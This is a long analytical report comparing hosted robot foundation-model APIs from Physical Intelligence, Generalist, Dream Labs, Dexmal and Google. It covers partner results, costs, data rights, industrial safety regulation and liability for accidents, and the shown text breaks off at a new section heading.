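Seventeen minutes of help in one block would be easy to plan for. Fifty interruptions of 20 seconds each add up to about the same, but somebody has to be ready for all of them. The obvious solution is for one remote worker to look after several robots. In theory, a worker could cover 28 robots that each need help 3.6% of the time, since 1/0.036 is about 28. In practice some robots will get stuck simultaneously. If n robots each need help a fraction q of the time, independently of one another, the share of time in which two or more need it at once is

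1 − (1−q)ⁿ − nq(1−q)ⁿ⁻¹

With 28 robots at 96.4% autonomy, two or more would need help at once 27% of the time, so robots would often stand idle waiting their turn. With ten robots, the figure is only 5%, but it rises to 19% if autonomy falls to 92%. A drop of 4.4 percentage points in autonomy therefore greatly reduces the number of robots one person can handle.

Whether the robot can be left alone between problems matters even more. Suppose a remote worker costs $25 an hour. If Ultra's robot needs help 3.6% of the time and the worker spends the rest of the time on other robots, the help costs 90 cents an hour, or about half a cent per item. If someone has to watch the robot for the whole shift, it costs 15 cents per item.

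Nobody can yet work out the full cost of a packed order, because Ultra has not published what its robot costs to run and the Pi API has no public price. At 165 items an hour, every dollar per hour that Physical Intelligence charged for inference would add 0.6 cents to the cost of each item.

Autonomy also doesn't guarantee success, since a robot that puts the wrong item in a bag without asking for help counts as autonomous at that moment. Ultra gives no figure for the errors its remote team misses. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated reliability at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, for simpler warehouse jobs such as moving items into a container. Packing an order is harder because it involves more steps, but customers will probably expect similar reliability.

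### Partner data in pre-training

Weave saw 42% fewer repeated missed grasps and 50% fewer interventions from having its data in π0.6's pre-training, but it does not report the starting numbers. The chart's scale runs to 20 interventions per load, which suggests that a specialist still had to step in several times even after the halving. Weave also does not report how many loads it counted. If it counted only a few, one tangled load could shift the result considerably.

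Ultra made the same kind of comparison, and its robots packed faster with the version whose pre-training included Ultra's data. The gain was less than 50 items an hour, since Ultra's chart covers only the range from 125 to 175. Unlike Weave's caption, Ultra's mentions 95% confidence intervals.

Because of these results, API customers can infer less from the February figures. A newcomer who only fine-tunes would get a model resembling the weaker version in each comparison. The essay doesn't specify which version of π0.6 reached 92% or 96.4%. If it was the stronger one, a developer with the same robot and demonstrations should expect worse results from the API, unless its newer model makes up the difference.

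### Almond's spacers

Almond, a San Francisco start-up, is the clearest example of a company making progress on its own through the API. Its two-armed robot, Axol, deburrs spacers, removing the rough edges that machining leaves on these small parts. The spacers go into Axol, and Almond wants the robot to eventually build itself. A video, shown at normal speed, features a model that came out of four days of work with the Pi API.

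Almond is also very small. Its job advertisement, *Assembly Production Technician*, lists a team of four and says the company is proving its robots on its own assembly line first. Four people could hardly have built and maintained a training system for a large robot model while designing a robot, so the API is more than a convenience for a company like this.

But Almond's team already had experience with robots. In its launch text, *Axol*, the company writes that it spent a year putting other makers' robots into factories and grocery stores, where they kept breaking. Cables failed, reach was limited, and recording data was too difficult. The team built Axol, which has a reach of 86 centimetres and a sustained payload of 4 kilograms, to solve those problems. Its designers knew what good recordings require before they uploaded any. They also chose the task, made the parts and worked in their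 own workshop, where a ruined spacer costs little. Coward's *Almond Wants to Put Their Dual-Arm Axol Robot on Your Assembly Line* describes the robot as a machine for factory work today, which full humanoids are not ready for. On a customer's line, Almond would have much less control over the parts and surroundings.

Physical Intelligence does not report how many demonstrations the four days involved, how many spacers Axol finishes in an hour or how many pass inspection. A video is a poor way to judge deburring, because a burr a tenth of a millimetre high would not be visible. The missing evidence would be easy to collect. If Axol deburred 60 spacers in a row and all of them passed inspection, Almond could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%, since a robot that failed 5% of the time would do this only about once in 22 tries.

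### The other API users

Physical Intelligence said it was impressed by how quickly the early API users got started and made progress. Progress could mean, for example, a rise in success rate from 20% to 50%, which would encourage a developer but leave the robot too unreliable to use in a kitchen. The early users also include Argon Robotics, Deft, Dream Machines, Foundry, Frontier Machines, General Instinct, Intuition.dev and Omakase.

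Some of the API users already had ties to Physical Intelligence. Ultra was a close partner long before the launch, and the hackathon entry carries the logo of Actor, another partner. Robot.com, a delivery-robot company formerly called Kiwibot, had fewer than 40 of its R-noid robots working for a dozen customers in June, according to Popa's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (2026). The R-noid is a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes, and it already ran on a Physical Intelligence model. 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Robot.com was also developing a custom model with Physical Intelligence at the time. One R-noid loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York. Robot.com's customers are real, but they came four months before the API, and the company had more help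 than a newcomer would get.

Formic offers robots to factories for a monthly fee. According to its website, it limits humanoid pilots to one task, one workstation and one shift, and expands them only if they make financial sense. The fee covers training, monitoring and remote human control when necessary. Whatever model Formic uses, its customers buy a finished service, with people available to handle failures.

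Chef Robotics, which builds robots for commercial kitchens, has published the most detailed numbers of any company in the API group, but they are for its own model. In *Building a General-Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation* (2026), the company reported that a two-armed robot could assemble a six-layer burger in under a minute. The robot succeeded 75% of the time after 26 hours of demonstrations and eight days of training. Cheese and lettuce caused the most trouble.

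Chef Robotics' *Building a General-Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation (Part 3)* (2026) describes how the company then improved the model. The company had the robot make burgers, kept the 56 runs in which every layer went on correctly at the first attempt, and retrained the model on those runs and the original 1,249 demonstrations. The success rate rose to 91.3%.

Chef Robotics explains that the robot's own runs look more like what its cameras capture at work than the human demonstrations do. The improvement is probably real, but the first figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 53% and 89%. The second comes from 80 attempts, which narrows the plausible range to between 83% and 96%. If the retraining had changed nothing, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The company also warns that a model trained on its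 own successes is exposed to a narrower range of situations and may handle rare ones less well.

A second dish took nearly as much human work as the first. The robot needed just over 25 hours of demonstrations to learn to fill a burrito bowl, according to Chef Robotics' *Building a General-Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation (Part 2)* (2026). Physical Intelligence promises that its latest model will reduce those hours. Chef Robotics is better placed than almost anyone to test that promise. It could fine-tune a π model through the API on the same burger demonstrations and count the burgers the robot makes, but it has published no such comparison.

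Until an API user reports results, Physical Intelligence's own attempt at the Holson challenges may be the closest guide to a newcomer's first result. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate in that attempt at about 52%. A newcomer will have less experience but a newer model, and some of the challenge tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, were harder than much factory work.

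## Data rights, physical safety and responsibility

A company that uses the Pi API sends Physical Intelligence recordings of its machines, premises and failures. Once the robot is working, the company also sends live camera images, about 173,000 in an eight-hour shift with three cameras and two requests a second. These images may show workers' faces, the addresses on parcels or a product that is not yet on sale.

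Physical Intelligence appears to have published no terms of service, privacy policy or retention rules for the API. A developer therefore can't find out before applying who owns a fine-tuned model, whether the company may train other models on the developer's recordings, how long it keeps them or whether it will delete them on request. Developers in the beta have presumably agreed to a contract, but it is not public.

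Physical Intelligence only hints in its launch post at how it uses customers' data, writing that the more people use its models, the more it learns about how to improve them. Its engineers may just study which tasks fail, or they may use customers' recordings to pre-train the next model. Sacra notes that releasing open models doesn't automatically give the company a right to customers' training data, so it would presumably need their permission.

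### What other providers' contracts allow

The closest public comparison is the *Platform Terms of Service* of Intrinsic, a robotics group at Google whose customers upload files and build robot applications with its software. Customers keep ownership of their files, and Intrinsic may use them to provide the service. Intrinsic may also use information derived from the files to improve its products, but only after mixing it with other information so that nobody can identify the customer's content. Intrinsic owns the "Services", which are defined at the end of the terms to include any model that it trains or improves with a customer's files.

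Some other AI companies promise more. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid the company to train models on customer content. The *Service Terms of Use* for Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service allow the company to use a customer's dataset only to provide the service and comply with the law. Customers can also download the models they fine-tune. Physical Intelligence hasn't described a way to do this with the Pi API, so a developer who left would probably have to train a new model elsewhere.

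A provider can delete a customer's recordings and any model it fine-tuned on them for that customer alone. But once the recordings have gone into a shared model, Stapp (2026) writes in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?*, there is no straightforward way to measure what one site contributed or to make the model unlearn it. The sure remedy is to retrain the shared model without them, which no provider will want to do for one customer. A customer who objects to its recordings being used in a shared model has to rule that out before uploading anything.

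### Helping a competitor's robot

Gashero, the engineer who compared the service to AI infrastructure, told 钛媒体 that recordings from real robots, failed attempts and a site's working procedures are often a robotics company's most valuable assets. He objects that if Physical Intelligence trains on them, the customer is improving, for free, a model that all its competitors can also use. He also sees a risk of leaks and expects the companies with the best data to be the least willing to share it.

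The partners' results show why a company might share its data anyway. Weave's robots needed half as many interventions when pre-training had included Weave's data. A rival laundry company would probably benefit from the same recordings, but the published results don't show how much. Physical Intelligence could find out by taking the versions of π0.6 pre-trained with and without Weave's data and fine-tuning both for a different company's folding robot. If the version pre-trained on Weave's data did much better there too, Gashero's objection would be serious. If most of the gain was specific to Weave's machines, sharing would do Weave little harm.

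Contracts can limit the damage. Stapp reports that large buyers now negotiate training rights and model ownership with their suppliers. A four-person start-up like Almond has much less bargaining power.

In the European Union, the Data Act also gives customers some protection. Whoever holds the data from a connected robot may use non-personal data only under a contract with the robot's user, even for maintenance or model training, according to *Data Act and Physical AI* by the law firm CMS. The data holder is usually the robot's manufacturer or the platform operator. It is less clear whether a company that only hosts the model counts as a data holder, though Intrinsic accepts that role for its platform in its European terms. CMS thinks a trained model's weights are very unlikely to count as data under the act, but the question is still open. If CMS is right, the act would give a customer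 access to data from its robots but no claim on the model. Images of workers are personal data, so data protection law also applies to them.

Many buyers would prefer to keep their data on site. Factories, public bodies and shops often need a private installation, a dedicated cloud or an on-site computer, according to 钛媒体. Customers can run π0 and π0.5 in these ways with openpi, but Physical Intelligence has announced only a hosted service for its latest models. If customers could run those models on site, they would no longer have to send out live images, but they would still have to upload their demonstrations unless training moved on site too.

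### Safeguards outside the model

An industrial robot needs protections that work whatever the model outputs. The main international standard, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The application needs its own part because an arm that is harmless with a sponge can be dangerous with a knife. The 2025 revision added rules for people and robots that share a workspace, which were previously in a separate document.

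The simplest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened. An emergency stop halts the arm even if movements remain in the action chunk. Where people work next to the robot, a safety controller can limit the arm's speed and how hard it may press against a body. It can also use a laser scanner to stop the arm when someone comes too close. The controller allows only those movements from the policy that are within its limits.

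These functions have to be on site because a slower reaction increases the distance needed to stop safely. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The scanner and controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to slow to a stop. Before the arm stops, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25, so the controller has to act when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. If the robot relied on a cloud model that took 0.4 seconds to react, the distance would grow to 1.67 metres, assuming that the model noticed the person and the connection held.

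Remote workers are no substitute either. Physical Intelligence's partner Ultra uses human intervention to make sure orders are correct, which is different from preventing injuries. Someone watching a video feed sees events after a delay and may be helping another robot when something goes wrong.

A safety controller can prevent only harms it can measure. It can detect that an arm is moving too fast, but not that the pan in the gripper is hot or that the robot has picked up cleaning fluid instead of cooking oil. For hazards like these, developers must rely on the model to act safely or keep the dangerous objects out of the robot's reach.

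### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

A common requirement for the safety functions of industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a developer wanted to show by testing alone that a policy met it. If the true rate were exactly one per million hours, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours would be

e^(−T/1,000,000)

This falls to 5% at about 3 million hours. The developer would therefore need to run 100 robots day and night for almost three and a half years without a dangerous failure, and would have to start again if the model changed.

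To certify an emergency stop, engineers use known failure rates for its relays and sensors, duplicate the important parts and calculate the combined risk. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a network with billions of weights. Test results from one site also may not hold at another because, as CMS points out, lighting, objects and human behaviour vary too much for anyone to describe them all in advance.

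The practical solution is to certify the controller and treat the policy as untrusted. The risk assessment then has to cover the worst movement the controller would allow, not just the movements the policy usually makes. This works well for a light arm behind a fence, but it is much harder for a machine like Actor's wheel loader, whose job requires dangerous levels of force and speed.

### When the model changes under an approved machine

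The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, and a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly in August 2026 still gives that date. Manufacturers cannot choose between the two at any point. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 must still follow the directive.

Two of the new requirements matter most for a robot on the Pi API. The first is that connecting a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, so the robot has to stay safe even if the gateway sends it a bad movement. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers' associations asked for more time to meet this requirement, until 11 December 2027. The associations put the cost of compliance at more than a million euros for each platform architecture.

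The other requirement is a stricter approval procedure for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A π model that only places brackets while a separate controller protects people probably doesn't need this procedure, but one that the robot relies on to notice people might. The associations complained that the wording was unclear. It is hard to apply to a hosted model, for example, because the weights stay the same while the robot works, but the provider can replace them at any time.

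The EU's AI Act would have added detailed duties for such systems, on matters such as data governance and cybersecurity, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this before the duties took effect for machinery. The Machinery Regulation will contain these requirements once the European Commission has written them, according to a UK government memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission has until August 2028 to write the requirements. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that workers lack equivalent protection until then. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but those standards cannot create legal protections.

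Physical Intelligence could replace a model after somebody has approved a robot that uses it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs new safeguards as a result. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A new model should rarely count as a substantial modification if the risk assessment already covers every movement the controller allows. The approval is much less secure if it assumes, for example, that the model always carries a blade pointing downwards.

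Customers could avoid most of this uncertainty if they could keep a fixed version of the model, test the new one on their robot and choose when to switch. Physical Intelligence has not announced whether it allows this. Intrinsic gives advance notice of updates, but its *Robot Operating Terms of Service* require customers to install critical ones within 15 days. If they don't, Intrinsic may suspend their access or install the update itself. These terms are sensible for a fault that could injure someone, but 15 days is a short time to retest a production line.

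### Who answers for an accident

Responsibility depends on what failed and who controlled it. The table shows who an injured person or an insurer would probably turn to first.

| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer first |
|---|---|
| The emergency stop did not work | The robot maker |
| The speed limit was too high for a space shared with people | The integrator, who built the robot into the workplace |
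| A supervisor switched off the scanner to save time | The operator, usually the employer |
| After a model update, the arm threw a part over a low fence | The integrator, for the fence, and possibly the model provider |

A small company may have several of these roles. When Almond uses its own robot to deburr spacers in its workshop, Almond is the robot maker, the integrator and the operator.

Suppliers use contracts to pass responsibility to their customers. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) classifies the arm of its four-legged robot Spot as "partly completed machinery", so European buyers have to assess its safety for their own use. Intrinsic requires customers to cover its costs if someone claims for an injury involving the customer's robots, and it generally limits its own liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. For a customer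 who paid $20,000, that would cover little of the cost of a serious accident. Physical Intelligence may use similar clauses, but its terms aren't public, so customers can't check before they apply.

Such contracts bind the companies that sign them, not the person who gets hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud. An injured worker could therefore claim directly against the maker of a defective model. In the United States, workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their employer, so injured workers tend to sue the companies that made or installed the machine.

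The injured person still has to find out what failed. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift that fails to brake automatically for a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. With a hosted model, the evidence is split between the customer, who has the robot and its safety controller, and Physical Intelligence, which has the model and knows which version was running. Developers should therefore keep their own log of the images they send, the movement commands they receive and every safety stop, and ask the provider to include the model version in each response.

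Some customers want the provider to share the risk. According to 钛媒体, if a platform supplies only logs and evaluations but takes no part in acceptance tests, rollbacks or compensation, customers can't hold it responsible for a failed task under the contract. Customers would rather pay for a definite result.

### Use policies

Physical Intelligence appears to have no public safety policy or list of forbidden uses for the API. In the launch post, it mentions robotic surgery and construction as examples of what companies might build, but doesn't say whether it would admit a surgical robot to the beta. It may decide such cases when it reviews applications.

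Google has published more about Gemini Robotics, its family of robot models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page lists that version as a private preview for partners. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes several layers of protection, none of them perfect by itself. Some are physical and operational, and others rely on the model to recognise dangers such as a child near an electrical socket. The models can also detect people entering the robot's work area, and Google has designed them to stop when this happens. But it warns that this is research, not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Google has not tested the models on every make of robot and holds users responsible for operating them safely.

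Intrinsic goes further and bans some uses, including nuclear facilities, air traffic control, weapons and anything else with a heightened risk of death or injury. That last category, read strictly, could include a driverless wheel loader, the first example in Physical Intelligence's launch post.

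## Generalist's waitlist and other ways to rent a robot model

Generalist, a company in San Mateo, California, that trains models for many kinds of robot, reportedly opened a waitlist for its own API on 13 October 2026, the same day as Physical Intelligence. The terms of the waitlist are unclear. Generalist's two main announcements earlier that year, in April and August, don't describe an API or give a price. In April, the company gave early-access partners its new model immediately and asked anyone else interested to email.

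Pete Florence and Andy Zeng, who had worked on robots at Google DeepMind, founded Generalist in 2024 with Andrew Barry, a former Boston Dynamics roboticist. In June 2026 the company raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation, according to the technology site tbreak.

### GEN-1: an hour of robot data per task

Generalist announced GEN-1 on 2 April, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). The model's pre-training data comes from people wearing cheap recording devices during ordinary activities, and none of it comes from robots. Generalist collected more than half a million hours of this data, while Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of its own robot data for π0. GEN-1 trains on robot data only during fine-tuning, when it has to learn both the robot and the task. Generalist used about one hour of robot data for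 each published result.

The headline result is an average success rate of 99%, against 64% for GEN-0, the company's model from November 2025. Those averages match exactly the three tasks for which Generalist gives separate rates:

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
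| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% fairly measures what pre-training contributes, because both columns use the same design. The rise from 64% to 99% has several possible causes. GEN-1 had more pre-training data, but Generalist also let it learn from its own attempts, added human guidance and changed how the model runs on the robot. A customer who gets the model without all of these changes might see a smaller improvement.

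Generalist does not give the number of attempts behind these rates. It does show long runs without human help: 86 T-shirts, more than 100 phones, 200 boxes, 200 vacuums and 1,800 blocks, and over an hour of sorting car parts into kits. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would get through 200 attempts in a row only about 13% of the time, so either the robots were better than 99% at boxes and vacuums, or Generalist showed the best of several runs. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the blocks, since a 99% robot would manage 1,800 in a row about once in 70 million tries.

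GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took roughly 34 seconds with identical boxes. The timing covers only the folding, not fetching the next box. The result doesn't show how GEN-1 would compare with the model behind the Pi API, because π0 dates from 2024 and Generalist compared GEN-1 with the later π\*0.6 only on a different box.

Neither of Generalist's posts lists the robots its models support. Elite Robots (2026), a maker of robot arms, announced that Generalist had used its arms to collect data and test GEN-1, and says they performed the long runs of blocks and boxes. Because no robot appears in the pre-training data, an unusual arm might be less of a handicap than it is with the π models, which have trained largely on light six-jointed arms. This is only a guess, since Generalist has not reported success rates for each robot.

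Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried with GEN-1 did not reach a 99% success rate, and that others would need an even higher rate to be useful. It also says the model's improvising can cause problems. For example, shaking a bag to settle its contents works if the bag holds socks but could break glasses.

### GEN-1.5: one demonstration, no retraining

In August Generalist presented a model that can attempt a task after seeing it once. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes how a person demonstrates the task with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's *context*, the material it can use at one time, and the robot starts immediately. Generalist calls this "physical prompting".

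The difference from fine-tuning is easy to write down. A policy f with weights θ computes an action a from an observation o. Fine-tuning on a set of demonstrations produces new weights θ′, and the robot then uses those:

a = f(o; θ′)

Prompting leaves the weights as they are and adds one demonstration d to the input:

a = f(d, o; θ)

GEN-1.5's context holds 30 seconds. A 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for what the robot has recently seen and done, and two such demonstrations leave six. This is one reason the tests used short tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar, opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet.

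| Data from the new task | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59%, average of ten tasks |
| One minute | 1 | 66.5%, one task |
| Five minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83%, average of ten tasks |

Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of training steps to learn a task. After ten steps, GEN-1.5's weights had changed by less than 0.15%, which suggests to Generalist that fine-tuning mostly rearranges skills the model already has.

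A robot that fails four times in ten isn't ready for a production line, and the company calls these rates modest. It also found that skills learned from a single demonstration break down more easily than fine-tuned ones. Researchers were excited that the model could learn from one demonstration at all. Ted Xiao, who used to work on Google's Gemini Robotics, called this a "holy grail" of the field, according to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. He considered GEN-1.5 the best result so far and said it reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time.

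Generalist makes the same comparison. GPT-3 averaged about 45% on a range of language tasks after one example and up to 65% after about a hundred. GEN-1.5's scores are higher, at 59% and 83%, but the 65% and 83% are not directly comparable. GPT-3 had all its examples in the prompt and its weights did not change, while GEN-1.5 needed some training to reach 83%.

It is also uncertain how new the ten tasks were. Generalist did not tailor the pre-training data to them, but it did not remove similar activities either, and half a million hours of human work surely include some tasks involving jars. The company says prompting is close to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. A customer with a truly unfamiliar task should therefore expect less than 59%.

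The best evidence that the model can go beyond its examples comes from a sweeping task. Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. The robot swept with a banana when given one instead of the brush, and when given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million scenes from the pre-training data and found nothing that closely resembled this. However, these are selected clips, and the post gives no success rate.

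The less the company fine-tunes the model, the more often it improvises like this. That creates a trade-off for customers. Some models trained only to put one block in one bowl also began sorting blocks by colour, and in a factory, a robot that tidies up unprompted may move a part that has to be in place for the next machine.

Two further findings could make prompts easier to produce. When the researchers put separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking out money into the context, the robot did one after the other, generating the movements in between itself. They also prompted a real robot with a demonstration from a simulator, although the pre-training data contained no simulations, so a developer may be able to record the prompt for some tasks before the robot arrives.

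### Dream Labs: a public API from $3 an hour

Dream Labs, a start-up founded by former Nvidia researchers, asks for no demonstration at all. On 19 October, six days after Physical Intelligence's announcement, it released Dream-1 through an API open to the public. The company also announced $90 million in seed funding.

Connecting a robot takes only a few lines of code. The developer's program gives a key, names the model, sends an observation and gets an action back. Dream Labs advertises that this works *zero-shot*, meaning without any training data from the robot or the task, and that users don't need to know machine learning.

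Dream-1 is a world action model. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language-action models handle new objects and words well but do badly with movements they were not trained on, especially in new surroundings. For example, a model may be able to identify a shoelace without having learned how it moves when somebody pulls it. Video shows how things move, and there is far more video of people than of robots.

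The model learns to predict both how the scene will change and which robot movements go with that change. If it predicts that a cup will rise from the table, it should also predict a gripper that closes and lifts. According to NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?*, learning both at once makes physically implausible movements less likely. When the robot is working, the model uses the instruction and the current view to compute a compressed description of the intended change, then derives the commands from that description without having to generate images. π0.7's subgoal images serve a similar purpose, but a separate model has to generate them in full.

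The Dream Labs team had worked on DreamZero, the model in the paper by Ye and colleagues. After further training on 30 minutes of data from a robot called YAM, DreamZero could do tasks on that robot that it had never been shown. Dream Labs writes that this used to take hundreds or thousands of hours of data from the same robot. The team wanted Dream-1 to work without even those 30 minutes of data.

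Dream-1 is for robots with two arms and parallel grippers, whose two fingers close towards each other, so the promise about "robots it has never seen" covers fewer machines than it suggests. Dream Labs claims that the model works on many robots of this type, including Baxter, a discontinued factory robot, and the PR2, a research robot released 18 years ago. The type excludes wheel loaders like Actor's and hands with five fingers. In the body of the announcement, the company more cautiously reports "early signs" of control over unseen robots.

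Most of the evidence is video. Twelve outside sites sent in clips, among them Hugging Face in Paris, the robot maker AgiBot in Shanghai and RoboCurve in San Francisco, which has also run its own test. The tasks include stacking cups, folding a box and pulling a tissue out of a packet. Dream Labs shows up to five attempts for each of 27 simulated robots and labels the attempts as selected. The clips from outside sites run at eight times normal speed, so a viewer would miss the half-second pauses that a slow connection can cause.

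In *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Dream-1 has an 80% success rate on simple pick-and-place jobs and is still at an early stage with some other tasks. He does not say how many attempts or robots were involved. π0.7 had a similar success rate, 60 to 80%, on new tasks and new pairings of task and robot. Unlike Dream-1, π0.7 had trained on the robots used in its tests, but its tasks included folding a shirt, which is much harder than moving a cup.

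Dream Labs advertises control without training data, but it also sells fine-tuning to customers who need factory-level precision. According to Koetsier, these customers send demonstrations to train on and get a custom model back within hours.

Koetsier's headline price of 75 cents an hour doesn't match the "from $3/hour" in the company's announcement, and he doesn't explain where his figure comes from. It is exactly a quarter of $3, so it may be a discount or a cheaper level of service, but that is speculation. $3 is the safer figure for a budget.

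At that price, a robot that works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, runs up $6,000 in annual API fees. Dream Labs points out that a capable pair of arms now sells for as little as $2,000. The fees would exceed the price of the arms after 667 hours, or about four months of eight-hour working days. A home robot that works an hour a day would cost about $90 a month in fees at $3 an hour and less than $23 at 75 cents.

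The home user matters because Dream Labs expects robots to catch on in homes first. It argues that nobody buys a robot until it is useful, but making it useful takes data that only exists once many people own one. A business compares a robot with a worker on cost, speed and reliability, but a consumer may buy one because it is fun. The company's example is Hugging Face's $399 Microduck, which sold more than 10,000 units in four days and whose main appeal is that it's cute. Those sales show that people will buy cheap robots for amusement, but not that they would pay by the hour for one that fails one time in five.

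### Dexmal and Google

Koetsier reports that Dream Labs describes its service as the first publicly available API for a robot foundation model. Dexmal could dispute that, since it announced its service in China more than three months before either American launch. Of the competing services, Dexmal's is the most similar to the Pi API.

Dexmal also offers training with corrections and RECAP, so on paper it is a better choice than the Pi API for a developer who wants a robot to learn from its own failures. How good Dexmal's starting model is compared with a π model may well matter more.

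In late October, 钛媒体 found that other Chinese developers of robot models had not clearly said whether they would follow Physical Intelligence.

Google divides its robot models into two products. When it released version 1.5 of Gemini Robotics in September 2025, it opened the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (short for "embodied reasoning"), to developers through its ordinary Gemini API. This model takes images and text as input and outputs text. If a developer asks where to grip a mug, it can return the position of the handle in the picture, but the developer has to provide the software that moves the arm there. The model can also split a job into steps and call the developer's own programs to carry them out.

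Gemini Robotics 1.5, the model that moves the arm, is available only to selected partners. Offering just the reasoning model more widely makes sense for safety, because its wrong answers still have to pass through software that the developer controls. But a small company without a good controller cannot get from Google what Dream Labs sells to anyone.

### The American offers side by side

| | Physical Intelligence | Generalist | Dream Labs | Google |
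|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Waitlist | Early-access partners since April; reported API waitlist | Open to the public | Reasoning model open to developers; action model for selected partners |
| Price | Not public | None in its model announcements | From $3 an hour | Reasoning model billed by use |
| Data needed | Demonstrations; amount not stated | About an hour of robot data for GEN-1; one demonstration or five minutes of data for GEN-1.5 | None to start; demonstrations for fine-tuning | None for the reasoning model |
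| Supported robots | "Every robot", but no list | No list | Two arms with parallel grippers | Any robot that has its own controller, for the reasoning model |
| Where the model runs | Cloud | Not stated | Cloud | Cloud; a compressed action model runs on the robot |
| Main evidence | Videos from partners and API users; papers on earlier models | Success rates on three tasks for GEN-1 and ten for GEN-1.5; long videos | Selected clips; a reported 80% on simple pick-and-place | Google's own tests and videos |

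The models cannot be ranked on this evidence. Generalist reports a 99% success rate on three tasks after fine-tuning, Dream Labs reports 80% on simple jobs without fine-tuning, and Physical Intelligence has published no success rates for the API. Each company also tested its own model.

Customers who can get access can now settle the question for themselves. A researcher who goes by 硅基漫步 told 钛媒体 that he would like to train a π model and his own on the same data and measure the gap. A fair test would also use the same robot and starting positions, and it would need more attempts than most companies report. A developer needs about 200 attempts with each model to have a good chance of telling one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. At a minute per attempt, the Dream-1 half of the test would take three hours and 20 minutes and cost $10 in fees, far less than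 the wages of the person who resets the objects.

### Fine-tuning, prompting or neither

The right method depends largely on how often the robot will repeat the job. Generalist's numbers allow a rough calculation. Suppose a person needs one minute to sort out each failure, and count only that time and the time spent recording data. One demonstration takes 12 seconds and gives 59% success, five minutes of data give 83%, and an hour gives 99%. For n repetitions, the human time in minutes is then

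- 0.2 + 0.41n with one demonstration,
- 5 + 0.17n with five minutes of data,
- 60 + 0.01n with an hour of data.

| Repetitions | One demonstration | Five minutes of data | An hour of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 100 | 41 minutes | 22 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 1,000 | 410 minutes | 175 minutes | 70 minutes |

The single demonstration is best for up to about 20 repetitions, the five minutes of data for up to about 340, and the hour of data for more than that. These thresholds are rough, because the 99% comes from a different model and different tasks, and resetting the scene between demonstrations also takes time. If a failure breaks an expensive part, careful training is worthwhile after far fewer repetitions.

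The calculation still explains why these companies can sell such different products. A factory that packs the same phone all year has good reason to record demonstrations for an hour, or even ten. A workshop that makes 15 brackets on Monday and 30 hinges on Tuesday has little reason to record for that long, and until now it had little reason to buy a robot that learns. In a household, the next job might be picking up spilled cereal, and recording even one demonstration may take more effort than doing the job by hand, so only zero-shot control makes sense.

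Prompting has a practical advantage when the provider replaces its model. A customer who fine-tuned the old version has to train again before testing. With prompts, the customer can give the new model the same recordings and go straight to testing, which is still necessary because the success rate may rise or fall.

Prompting also reduces how much data a customer has to hand over in advance. A 12-second clip of somebody opening a jar reveals much less than an hour of recordings from a production line. With a cloud model, however, the robot still sends just as many live camera images to the provider.

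## General-purpose language models as robot controllers

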